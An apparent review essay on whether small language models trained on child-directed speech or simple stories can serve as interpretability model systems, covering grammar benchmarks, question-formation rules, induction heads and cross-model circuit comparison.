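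Word frequency can distort the result, because a common word raises a sentence's total score whether or not the sentence is grammatical. Given "the pilot smiles" and "the pilot smile", a model that ignored the word "pilot" would choose whichever verb form it had seen more often. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models got 100 per cent of such pairs right with "is" but only about 60 per cent with "swims".

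The distortion can push a score below chance. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a model trained on 100 million words of French scored 34 per cent on minimal pairs translated from English. In one group of pairs, the correct sentence contained *médecin* (doctor) where the wrong one had the more frequent *chaise* (chair), and the model preferred the wrong sentence.

### The same model raised on different text

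*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) compared five corpora of about 29 million words each. One was the English part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. Another was TinyDialogues, a collection of GPT-4-generated conversations involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The others were Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and a mixture of texts from BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears.

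They trained two kinds of model on each corpus. GPT-2 predicts the next word, while RoBERTa, a masked model, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Besides testing the models on Zorro, they scored how closely the similarity between a model's vectors for two words matched people's similarity ratings, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Corpus | GPT-2, Zorro | GPT-2, word similarity | RoBERTa, Zorro | RoBERTa, word similarity |
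|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

GPT-2's grammar scores varied little with the choice of training text, but its word-similarity scores varied a lot. CHILDES gave both GPT-2 and RoBERTa their worst word-similarity scores. Feng and colleagues point out that its utterances average about four words, compared with 13 in TinyDialogues, and that real transcripts contain false starts and garbled words. RoBERTa's grammar scores varied much more than GPT-2's, with TinyDialogues 16 points ahead of every other dataset. A finding about what one type of model can learn from a corpus may therefore not hold for another type.

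They also varied the order of the text. GPT-2 scored 75.6 per cent on Zorro when the CHILDES conversations ran from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6 per cent in the reverse order and 76.9 per cent in random order. These gaps are not much larger than the spread between training runs, so they give no evidence that training on the youngest children's conversations first helps. Shuffling the utterances inside each conversation somewhat reduced the performance of models trained on CHILDES, especially on word similarity, but had little or no effect on those trained on TinyDialogues.

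In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues found that a small masked model trained on five million words of speech to children did about as well on grammar as a much larger one trained on 30 billion words written for adults. To test this result, Padovani and colleagues trained identical models on CHILDES and on equal amounts of Wikipedia in English, French and German, using between two and four million words per corpus.

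Results on the existing tests varied by test. GPT-2-style models trained on English CHILDES and on English Wikipedia both scored 61 per cent on BLiMP. The CHILDES models did better on Zorro, by 76 per cent to 69, partly because it includes items about questions, which make up 40 per cent of the English CHILDES utterances. The motherese studies also found their clearest effect on children in yes/no questions. The Wikipedia models did better on subject–verb agreement in all three languages, by 11 to 16 points.

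Because word frequency might explain some of this, they built a new agreement test. They chose nouns and verbs that occur in both corpora and spread them across ten frequency bands. They also kept the verb fixed and changed the subject, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The score compares the probability of the same verb v in the two contexts:

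ΔP = log P(v | correct context) − log P(v | incorrect context)

A model that ignores the subject gives the verb the same probability in both sentences, so ΔP is zero no matter how common the verb is. In this example, ΔP is also zero for a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, because that noun is "guards" in both sentences.

On the version with words chosen from CHILDES, the Wikipedia models still scored higher in all three languages, with 72 per cent in English, 86 in French and 83 in German, against 63, 78 and 73 for the CHILDES models. The researchers think Wikipedia's more varied wording leaves less room for memorising particular combinations. Sentence length may matter too. English sentences average 6 words in CHILDES and 25 in Wikipedia, so CHILDES probably contains few verbs far from their subjects. If so, the simple text presents an easier version of the agreement problem,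 which is how the coverage premise can fail.

### Grammar comes before knowledge of the world

In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts from cameras worn by children in 20 families. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens per family and totalled 2.8 million. GPT-2 averaged 55 per cent on Zorro when trained on one family's transcripts and 67 per cent when trained on all of them. Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families could score several points apart.

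World knowledge did not improve. The model trained on all the families' transcripts scored 50.1 per cent on EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell a plausible situation from an implausible one, and 50.5 per cent on COMPS, which tests whether a model extends the properties of a category to a new member. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the failure, because the researchers had removed every test item containing a word that the transcripts lacked.

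The amount of text may limit these models more than its simplicity does. When the same researchers trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of TinyDialogues, scores on all four of their tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. But the French model in *Right Tool, Right Job* was still at chance on EWoK after 100 million words. Adding Wikipedia text chosen for the test didn't help, and neither did letting the model look up relevant passages. The easy facts that story models get right, such as that cows can't fly, are ones a children's story is likely to rely on.

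The BabyLM competition gives a better idea of how much grammar models can learn from limited text. It has run since 2023, and its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of training text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews its best entries along with related studies. The highest BLiMP scores were 81 per cent at 10 million words and 86 per cent at 100 million, compared with close to 90 per cent for an individual person. Models that did poorly on a construction at 10 million words generally did not improve on it with more training text. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 65 per cent on a test of the rarer constructions that linguists debate, and was hardly above chance at forming questions.

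These scores are weaker evidence about children's language than the competition's name suggests. The 2024 winner trained on a mixture containing only about 10 per cent speech to children, and the rest included educational web pages and synthetic textbooks. Many entries also train on the same text about ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent relation between the share of speech to children and a model's grammar scores.

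The newest comparison, *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026), trained several kinds of model on either the BabyLM mixture or the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, using 10 million and 37 million words of each. Models trained on the BabyLM mixture scored higher in all 20 matched comparisons on BLiMP. Those trained on *Britannica* scored higher in 18 of 20 on entity tracking, in which the model reads about objects moving between boxes and must choose the correct final arrangement. Neither corpus gave an advantage on EWoK, so even training on an encyclopaedia did not produce measurable world knowledge at this scale.

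An obvious explanation for the tracking result is document length. Half the documents in the BabyLM mixture have five words or fewer, while the median *Britannica* article has 318. A model can't learn to track a box through six moves from documents that contain only one remark. By that reasoning, TinyStories, with about 175 words per story, should be better training data for tracking than transcribed speech, but this study did not include it.

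But entity-tracking scores are easy to misread. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that masked models score about 42 per cent on the task before any training, far above the nominal chance level, because the scoring method is sensitive to the length and frequency of the answers. Even after training, those models did best on the items with the most moves, which ought to be the hardest. Vaira and colleagues used next-word models, so this fault may not affect their results. But for one of their small models, *Britannica* was 3 points ahead in one training run and 6 points behind in another. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both entity tracking and EWoK as supplementary measures because they seem noisier than BLiMP.

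### What restricted text covers

The table sorts abilities by how well a small model learns them from children's language or simple stories. In the rows on questions and world knowledge, "not at all" means only that models haven't learned the ability at the scales tested so far.

| Ability | Covered? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of short sentences | Well | GPT-2 scores 78% or more on Zorro with each corpus of 29 million words |
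| Keeping a short story consistent | Well | 9.3 out of 10 for a story model with enough width and depth |
| Following simple instructions | Partly | Needs at least two layers, and stories that come with instructions |
| Subject–verb agreement | Partly | CHILDES models trail Wikipedia models by 8 to 21 points on the frequency-matched tests |
| Word meaning | Partly | Match with human ratings of 0.24 from CHILDES and 0.42 from TinyDialogues, for GPT-2 |
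| Tracking objects that move | Partly | *Britannica* usually beats the BabyLM mixture, but the test is unreliable |
| Forming complex questions | Not at all | Near chance with up to 50 million words |
| General world knowledge | Not at all | Near chance on family transcripts and on 100 million words of French |
| Working through long documents or code | Not at all | Stories average 175 words and use a small child's vocabulary |

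A good score in the upper rows is evidence only about behaviour, because models that work differently can get the same score. Suppose an agreement test has 100 sentences, and 80 of them have no misleading noun between the subject and the verb. A model that always matches the verb to the nearest noun gets those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A model that finds the true subject but makes mistakes at random on a fifth of the sentences also scores 80. Scoring the two kinds of sentence separately would distinguish these models. Next-word models trained on CHILDES do in fact tend to form questions by a rule about word order instead of sentence structure.

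Even a perfect score on both kinds of sentence would not show which heads and neurons produce the correct verb form. One could patch the activations at "farmers" in "the farmers next to the guards" into a run on "the farmer next to the guards". If the model then assigns a higher probability to "arrive" than to "arrives", the activations at the subject carry the information that the verb depends on. Patching individual heads would show which of them move that information to the position where the model predicts the verb.

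## Whether restricted text settles which rule a model learns

A model can form every question in its training text correctly and still follow the wrong rule, if the text contains no sentence where that rule fails. A circuit that carries out the wrong rule would then look correct. English yes/no questions are the standard example.

### Two rules for one question

English speakers turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question by moving "can" to the front, which gives "Can the boy who has talked read?" They move "can" because it is the main auxiliary, the one that goes with the main verb, while "has" belongs to the relative clause "who has talked". Linguists call this rule hierarchical because identifying the main auxiliary depends on how the words group into phrases. A simpler, linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which here gives the ungrammatical "Has the boy who talked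 can read?"

The two rules produce the same question from most sentences. "Those are your checkers" has only one word that could move, so both rules produce "Are those your checkers?" The result is also the same when a relative clause comes at the end of the sentence. In "The boy can read the book that has fallen", "can" is both the first auxiliary and the main one. The rules produce different questions only when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "the boy who has talked". Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences children hear could show which rule is correct. They counted 0.22 per cent in a broader mixture of speech and simple writing.

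Children arrive at the hierarchical rule anyway. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 with children between three and five. Yang and colleagues, citing that study, report that children up to about four and a half got 38 per cent of such questions right, and those between that age and nearly six got 80 per cent. Most of the mistakes were still consistent with the structure of the sentence. In "Can the boy who has talked can read?", for example, the child fronts the right auxiliary but also leaves it in place. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues found occasional errors that fit the linear rule.

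Many linguists conclude that children must start with a bias towards hierarchical rules, because what they hear barely distinguishes those rules from linear ones. A standard transformer has no such bias built in.

### Models trained on speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained models on the North American English part of CHILDES, leaving out the children's own utterances, for a total of 9.6 million words. They trained ten four-layer transformers and ten LSTMs (recurrent networks like Elman's but with a more elaborate memory), each from a different random starting point.

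Both kinds of model learned to predict the corpus well. The usual measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier words))

which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has left to choose from at each step. The transformers averaged 19.7 on text they had not seen and the LSTMs 20.1. A good model that looked only at the previous four words scored 24.4. Most runs also did well on Zorro.

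To find out which rule the models had learned, Yedetore and colleagues gave them six versions of each question. Each version fronts one of the two auxiliaries and then deletes the first, the main one or neither. For the boy who can read, the six are:

| Fronted | Deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| has | has | Has the boy who talked can read? (linear rule) |
| has | can | Has the boy who has talked read? |
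| has | neither | Has the boy who has talked can read? |
| can | has | Can the boy who talked can read? |
| can | can | Can the boy who has talked read? (hierarchical rule) |
| can | neither | Can the boy who has talked can read? |

The second version looks grammatical in writing only because the past participle of "read" is spelled the same as its base form. With "try" as the main verb, it would be "Has the boy who has talked try?", which is ungrammatical.

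The models most often gave the highest probability to versions of this second kind. These differ from the correct question only in the first word, so a model can reject them only by connecting that word with a verb at the other end of the sentence. The models chose the correct question second least often. Many of the children fronted "can" and deleted nothing. Even if we also count that version, fully hierarchical choices made up only 26 per cent of the total for the LSTMs and 27 per cent for the transformers. Picking at random among the six versions would give 33 per cent.

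A weaker test could easily have hidden this. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the best entries were nearly perfect on a simpler test of moving the auxiliary. If the only alternative to the correct question is "Has the boy who talked can read?", a model might reject it just because "talked can" is an unusual pair of words.

Because judging questions differs from producing them, Yedetore and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 real examples from CHILDES such as "you can spell your name" and "can you spell your name?" Some models learned only this task, and others first learned to predict the whole corpus. The models began nearly every question with the right word on similar examples held back from training. On sentences like the one about the boy, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Pretraining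 on the corpus made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

These models only loosely followed a linear rule, though. Their behaviour depended on which auxiliaries were in the sentence. With some pairs they usually fronted the first auxiliary, with others they usually fronted the same word wherever it stood, and with a few they mostly produced an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence. A researcher who examined the internals of such a model might find a collection of mechanisms tied to particular words rather than a single circuit for forming questions.

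These models had many ordinary questions to learn from. A parsed part of CHILDES alone supplied more than 13,000 yes/no questions for the second experiment. But the training set was at the low end of the 10 to 33 million words that Yedetore and colleagues estimate a child has heard by age three, so more text might have helped.

Yang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-type transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of transcribed speech, stories (including some from TinyStories) and simple writing. On pairs of questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the models scored 55, 53, 54 and 52 per cent, so ten times as much text of this kind gave no improvement. They also trained models on the three smaller sets without the few sentences that distinguish the rules, and the scores hardly changed.

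Models trained on Wikipedia did a little better, at 59 to 61 per cent. (The transformers' accuracies contradict Yang and colleagues' discussion, which lists question formation among the areas where child-scale text has the advantage.) GPT-2 itself, which learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, scored 79 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every type of question in the test. The small models don't follow the rule that describes GPT-5.4's behaviour.

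The same text that leaves one rule undecided can go some way towards settling another. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" must refer to the girl. The transformers' accuracy on such sentences rose from 53 per cent at 10 million words to 73 per cent at 100 million.

### A result that points the other way

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, found that models pretrained on speech to children followed the hierarchical rule more often than models pretrained on Wikipedia. They pretrained models on 5 million words of speech to children from CHILDES or 10 million words of Wikipedia, then trained them further on 100,000 artificial examples that fit both rules. They tested the models on sentences with a relative clause in the subject. Their best CHILDES model fronted the main auxiliary 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the same design pretrained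 on Wikipedia. The CHILDES models scored higher in all eight configurations.

Five million words of CHILDES were enough for a model to pass 50 per cent. It took about 100 million words of ordinary web pages or Wikipedia's simplified-English edition, and a billion words of regular Wikipedia. Mixing CHILDES into 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text did not help.

This result seems to contradict Yedetore and colleagues' findings, but the experiments differ in several ways. Yedetore and colleagues' first experiment measured which questions a model already assigned high probability, while Mueller and Linzen measured which rule a model adopted after further training on a task that allowed either rule. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Yedetore and colleagues' second experiment also trained pretrained models on examples that mostly fit both rules, and also scored the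 first word.

The models were different too. Mueller and Linzen's had an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output. In pretraining they filled in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next word. They were also deeper, with eight layers in each half of the best one. A version with two layers in each half fronted the right auxiliary only 49 per cent of the time. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it's hard to say which matters most. Mueller and Linzen also pretrained each configuration only once, so some of the differences between their results could be due to chance.

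The training objective can change which rule a model learns even when the text stays the same. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sentences with five different objectives. Predicting every next word was the only objective that gave consistently hierarchical behaviour across their five tasks. On English questions, models trained this way averaged about 75 per cent over five runs, some of which reached 100. Models trained to predict only the output question from the statement usually failed. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) also trained its models to produce only the output, which probably explains why it reported a strong preference for the linear rule.

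Why would predicting every word help? The linear rule is simpler as a rule about questions, but a model that predicts whole sentences has much more to account for than the first word of a question. Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars by how well they balance fit and simplicity:

log P(grammar | text) = log P(text | grammar) + log P(grammar) + constant

The first term on the right rewards a grammar for making the text probable, and the second penalises a complicated grammar. Hierarchical grammars usually scored higher on their data, because one set of phrase rules covers many kinds of sentence. In a case where a linear grammar scored higher, the transformers failed to generalise hierarchically. This is a correlation across a few artificial datasets, but it suggests that the rest of the text can determine which rule a model learns when the questions leave it open.

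### The sentences that decide

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this idea directly in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using six-layer transformers and an artificial English of 72 words. Every question in the training data fit both rules. The models also had to copy some statements, and the researchers varied only these statements.

Some of the statements were centre-embedded, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The boy who has talked can read". Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, as in "The boy can read the book that has fallen". With right-branching statements, or with no statements to copy, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. With only centre-embedded statements, most runs learned it. All the models scored 100 per cent on new questions of the kind they had trained on.

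A model can therefore learn to turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question without seeing similar sentences turned into questions. Copying many such sentences is enough. Qin and colleagues think this is because of what the model has to predict. In a right-branching sentence, the verb comes right after its subject, so the previous word or two are a good guide. In the sentence about the boy, the clause "who has talked" separates "boy" from "can". Such clauses vary in length, so keeping track of phrases is the more efficient way to predict the next word.

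Mixed data gave less predictable results. To measure how much a model's behaviour changed during training, Qin and colleagues checked its accuracy on the deciding questions every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t − 1)|

where T is the set of checks. A run that swings between 20 and 80 per cent at every check has a TV of 0.6, and a run that has settled has a TV near zero. Runs that settled ended close to either 0 or 100 per cent, so they had adopted one rule or the other completely. When the copied statements mixed both types, identical data could lead to either rule depending on the random starting point, and many runs never settled. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 starting points per setting and several model sizes, and also describes the results as falling into two clusters.

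The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. With fewer than 5 structures among the centre-embedded statements, models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule. But variety alone doesn't favour the correct rule. When 99 per cent of the statements were right-branching, more variety in the remaining 1 per cent made the models settle on the linear rule.

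This is a problem for simplified text, which tends to have short sentences and repeated patterns. It also seems to conflict with Mueller and Linzen's finding that simpler text works better. But simple vocabulary and simple grammar may have different effects, and a corpus can use a few words in many constructions and still contain plenty of centre-embedded sentences. Mueller and Linzen did not separate the two kinds of simplicity, and Qin and colleagues' language already had a very small vocabulary. A good test would be to add centre-embedded sentences to a collection like TinyStories without adding new words.

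### Two circuits in one model

If the text fits two rules, a single model may contain both. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both rules by pruning, which removes attention heads from a trained model without changing the remaining weights. Their method puts a gate on every head and adjusts the gates to minimise the model's error plus a penalty for each gate left open.

The researchers took a partly trained model that got 30 per cent of the deciding questions right. When they chose the gates using 100 of those questions, the surviving heads got 100 per cent right. They then chose gates that kept the model accurate on the ambiguous questions but minimised its accuracy on the deciding ones. The surviving heads got every ambiguous question right and every deciding question wrong, as the linear rule would. They could still find both subnetworks late in training, when the full model's behaviour had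 become mostly hierarchical.

Pruning might create these subnetworks instead of discovering them. The same procedure found nothing in networks with random weights, but that control is fairly weak, because a trained network has many useful parts that pruning could recombine. Changing the training data gave a better control. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, the hierarchical subnetwork disappeared.

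This is a serious problem for the faithfulness test, which checks whether a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without the rest of the network. The linear subnetwork would pass on ambiguous questions, so a researcher could confirm that it always gives the right answer to them and still be wrong about how the full model handles the boy who can read.

A circuit from a small model is therefore informative about a larger one only if the small model's training text includes sentences that distinguish the rival rules. Otherwise, which rule the model learns depends on things like the objective, the depth of the network and the random starting point, and there is little reason to expect a frontier system to learn the same one. Sentences that aren't examples of the behaviour itself can also distinguish the rules, as Qin and colleagues' copied statements show. But the researcher has to think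 of the rival rules and test the circuit on sentences where their predictions differ.

### Looking back or remembering

The same problem arises for induction heads. A model that continues "Mia Fox ran. Mia" with "Fox" may be using an induction head to look back at what followed the first "Mia". But if Mia's surname is Fox in every story, the model could have memorised the surname.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using handwritten characters in place of words. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead look the label up in the sequence.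 To see which it did, they tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, which it could label only by looking back, and on familiar characters missing from the context, which it could label only from memory.

Looking back became more common as the share of bursty sequences rose. It also became more common as the number of characters went from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800, which made each one rarer and harder to memorise. Models generally did one or the other. They did both only when some characters were much more frequent than others, following

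p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

where x is a character's rank from most to least common. At α = 1, which is about right for words in natural languages, the models memorised the ten most common characters and looked up the rest. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never learned to look back on these data, so the architecture matters as well.

Children's stories are bursty, since a story about a banana mentions the banana repeatedly. But a small vocabulary means fewer rare words, which makes memorising easier. We can't tell from Chan and colleagues' results which effect is stronger in language, partly because their models had to predict only one label per sequence.

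In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer language models on ordinary web text. Whether induction heads formed depended mainly on how often pairs of tokens recurred in the context and how reliably the second token followed the first. None formed when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the training passages contained a repeated pair. Single utterances from CHILDES are therefore probably too short, while a TinyStories story is long enough for plenty of repetition. Simple stories may well present the problem that induction heads solve, even if they don't determine which rule a model learns for forming questions.

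Finding the head still doesn't show which method a model uses. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on a version of Chan and colleagues' task. The models first learned to look back, then gradually switched to a mixture of looking back and memory. They recalled a character's label from training, but used it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context.

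Suppose Mia's surname has always been Fox, and the model now reads "Mia Bell met Tom Fox. Mia". A model that looks back predicts "Bell". A model that uses the mixed method finds "Fox" in the context and copies it. Singh and colleagues used the same kind of swap to track the change. The second-layer heads, which had worked as induction heads, stayed almost the same throughout. In the first layer, heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. A researcher who identified only the second-layer heads would have seen no difference between the two methods, which also give the same answer on the original training sequences.

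## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

To test the convergence premise, researchers have to decide what counts as the same solution, and there are at least four possibilities.

### Four kinds of sameness

Two models have the same behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but their representations can still differ. For example, one model might continue "Mia Fox ran. Mia" with "Fox" by looking back at the earlier text, while another does so because it has memorised Mia's surname. The first model stores at "Fox" the fact that "Mia" came just before it, which the second doesn't need to make the same prediction.

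Models with the same representation hold the same information in a corresponding form, but they may use it differently. For example, suppose two models are given the prompt "The key is in box D and the rose is in box C. What is in box D?" and both record each object's place in the list and the letter of its box. One model finds that box D came first and retrieves the first object, while the other retrieves the object with the letter D. A researcher could tell these two algorithms apart by patching in different information about place and leaving the letters unchanged, because only the model that retrieves by place would change its answer.

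Models can also run the same algorithm on different components. Swapping two attention heads in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model attach adjectives to their nouns, so that "quick" and "brown" go with "fox". We have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this in a retrained copy, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. It might still happen in layer 4, since information flows from earlier layers to later ones.

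Even a shared component doesn't guarantee a shared algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes work on the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink. The attention head that copies the name into the answer kept that role across differently worded prompts, but the signals it carried differed entirely between them.

To argue from small models to large ones, researchers need to show that both use the same algorithm. Matching behaviour isn't enough, because a model can behave correctly while following the wrong rule, as some did when forming questions. The heads involved don't need to have the same numbers in a frontier system as in a story model. Researchers can't observe an algorithm directly, so they infer it from measurements such as where heads attend and what happens when they remove heads.

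### Five ways to compare circuits

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because no two brains match cell for cell. They compare cells by properties such as gene expression, connections and patterns of firing. Trott proposes five comparable axes for circuits in language models and applies them to the induction head:

| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they … | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Heads that meet the definition form in models of various sizes |
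| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | They follow similar paths during training |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or equally far through the network | They tend to form at similar relative depths |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way | They work with a previous-token head |
| Configurational | occupy the same region of the space of possible weights or activations | Trott knows of no study that has tested this |

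Trott regards only the functional axis as strictly necessary. Agreement on the others makes it more plausible that two circuits are the same, and disagreement can be informative if it corresponds to a known difference between the models. Induction heads do well on this scheme, but their relational match is partly true by definition because the usual account of an induction circuit includes a previous-token head. Finding one in every induction circuit is therefore not an independent discovery.

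Trott also suggests why induction heads recur so reliably. They work on sequences of tokens, which the model itself processes, and continuing a repeated sequence directly helps predict the next token. Researchers did not start from a human category and then look for heads that fit it. The search for many mechanisms that matter for safety, such as one for deceiving an overseer, would start from a human category, so the success of induction heads may be a poor guide to how well those mechanisms would match between models.

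### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which are among the simplest attention heads. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, whose developers released copies saved during training. Trott used nine training runs, each with a different random seed, at each of four sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

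The models read English stories, and for each head Trott calculated the average attention to the previous token:

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A(i, i − 1) is head h's attention weight from token i to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no token before it. In a sentence of four tokens, attention weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 give an R of 0.8, so on average 80 per cent of the head's attention goes to the previous token.

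At every size, strong previous-token heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher peaks. The curves of two runs correlated at 0.99 on average if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they were not. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly.

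The heads' position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Even their relative depth matched poorly between models of different sizes, although they tended somewhat towards the middle layers. Across these 36 runs, previous-token heads consistently form after about two billion tokens, but the layer they form in can change when the same model is retrained.

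However, the timing probably depends on Pythia's text and training settings. A story model sees fewer than two billion tokens in one pass through its corpus, yet Eldan and Li found heads in one that attended a fixed distance back. Similar timing is also weak evidence that two circuits are the same, because several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form between two and ten billion tokens, according to Trott.

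This study measured only where heads attend, which does not establish what they do. For example, Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", where the first word decides the sense of "lamb". One head in the 14-million-parameter model gave the deciding word 76 per cent of its attention on average. But the deciding word always came immediately before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would have produced the same pattern.

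They therefore inserted filler between the two words, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and wrote other sentences in which a verb settled the meaning. The small model's heads worked poorly on these sentences, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the deciding word. Ablating the heads made disambiguation worse, especially in the small model, so its heads did contribute, but they seem to have used a cruder method that depended on the deciding word's position. A researcher who tested only the original sentences could easily have matched heads that do different things in the two models.

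### Whether findings need to generalise

Some would object that interpretability should describe individual models, so findings need not generalise. Trott replies that researchers generally aim for more than that, and that their work would be far more manageable if findings carried over between models. The objection makes more sense for someone studying a widely used system than for someone studying a story model, which hardly anyone cares about for its own sake.

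Automation is a more serious challenge. If software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, nobody would need to guess at them from a smaller one. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how models resemble one another, and that a theory of these resemblances would itself be a sign of progress. This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't answer most of the practical objection, because researchers with a reliable tool for analysing frontier systems would use story models mainly to check the tool.

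Trott accepts that previous-token heads are simple and that the Pythia models are closely related, and presents the study as a minimum test, since findings that didn't generalise here would be unlikely to generalise elsewhere. Most models come without repeated training runs or saved checkpoints. Existing models are also not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes. In Trott's view, these limits make generalisation harder to study but no less important, and researchers can still compare layers and connections without checkpoints.

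### Counting mechanisms in one model

Automated tools for finding circuits can return one circuit where a model uses two mechanisms, or several circuits where it uses one. A researcher has to determine how many mechanisms each model uses before comparing models.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks: working out who receives a drink, finding objects in boxes, adding numbers and continuing repeated sequences. Variants differed in complexity, wording or subject matter. For example, one replaced people's names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. For each variant, they kept the 5 per cent of connections with the highest estimated importance and then tried the circuit on other variants of the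 same task. They scored it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all the circuit's components overwritten using an altered prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The failures could be large. In Qwen's box task, when the question was about the eighth object in a list, the circuit found for the first object scored 0.27, while the circuit found for the eighth scored 0.93. In the repeated-sequence task, which is associated with induction heads, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

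Transfer in one direction is hard to interpret, since one circuit might contain the other. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs are the switch from names to letters, which failed in every model. That switch may change the task itself, because the lettered prompt ends with "Person", a word that has already appeared before both X and Y, so an induction head could help to suggest a letter. The prompt with names doesn't provide this cue.

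The count of seven failed pairs also depends on where Rai and colleagues set the threshold for failure. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than chance differences between test prompts would explain. In one of the seven pairs, the borrowed circuit scored 0.92 in one direction and the variant's own circuit scored 0.98, an unrounded gap of 5.9 percentage points against a threshold of 5.3. The threshold also doesn't account for how much a circuit changes when the search runs again on new prompts. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, measured as the connections they shared divided by all the connections in either, compared with 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven failed pairs.

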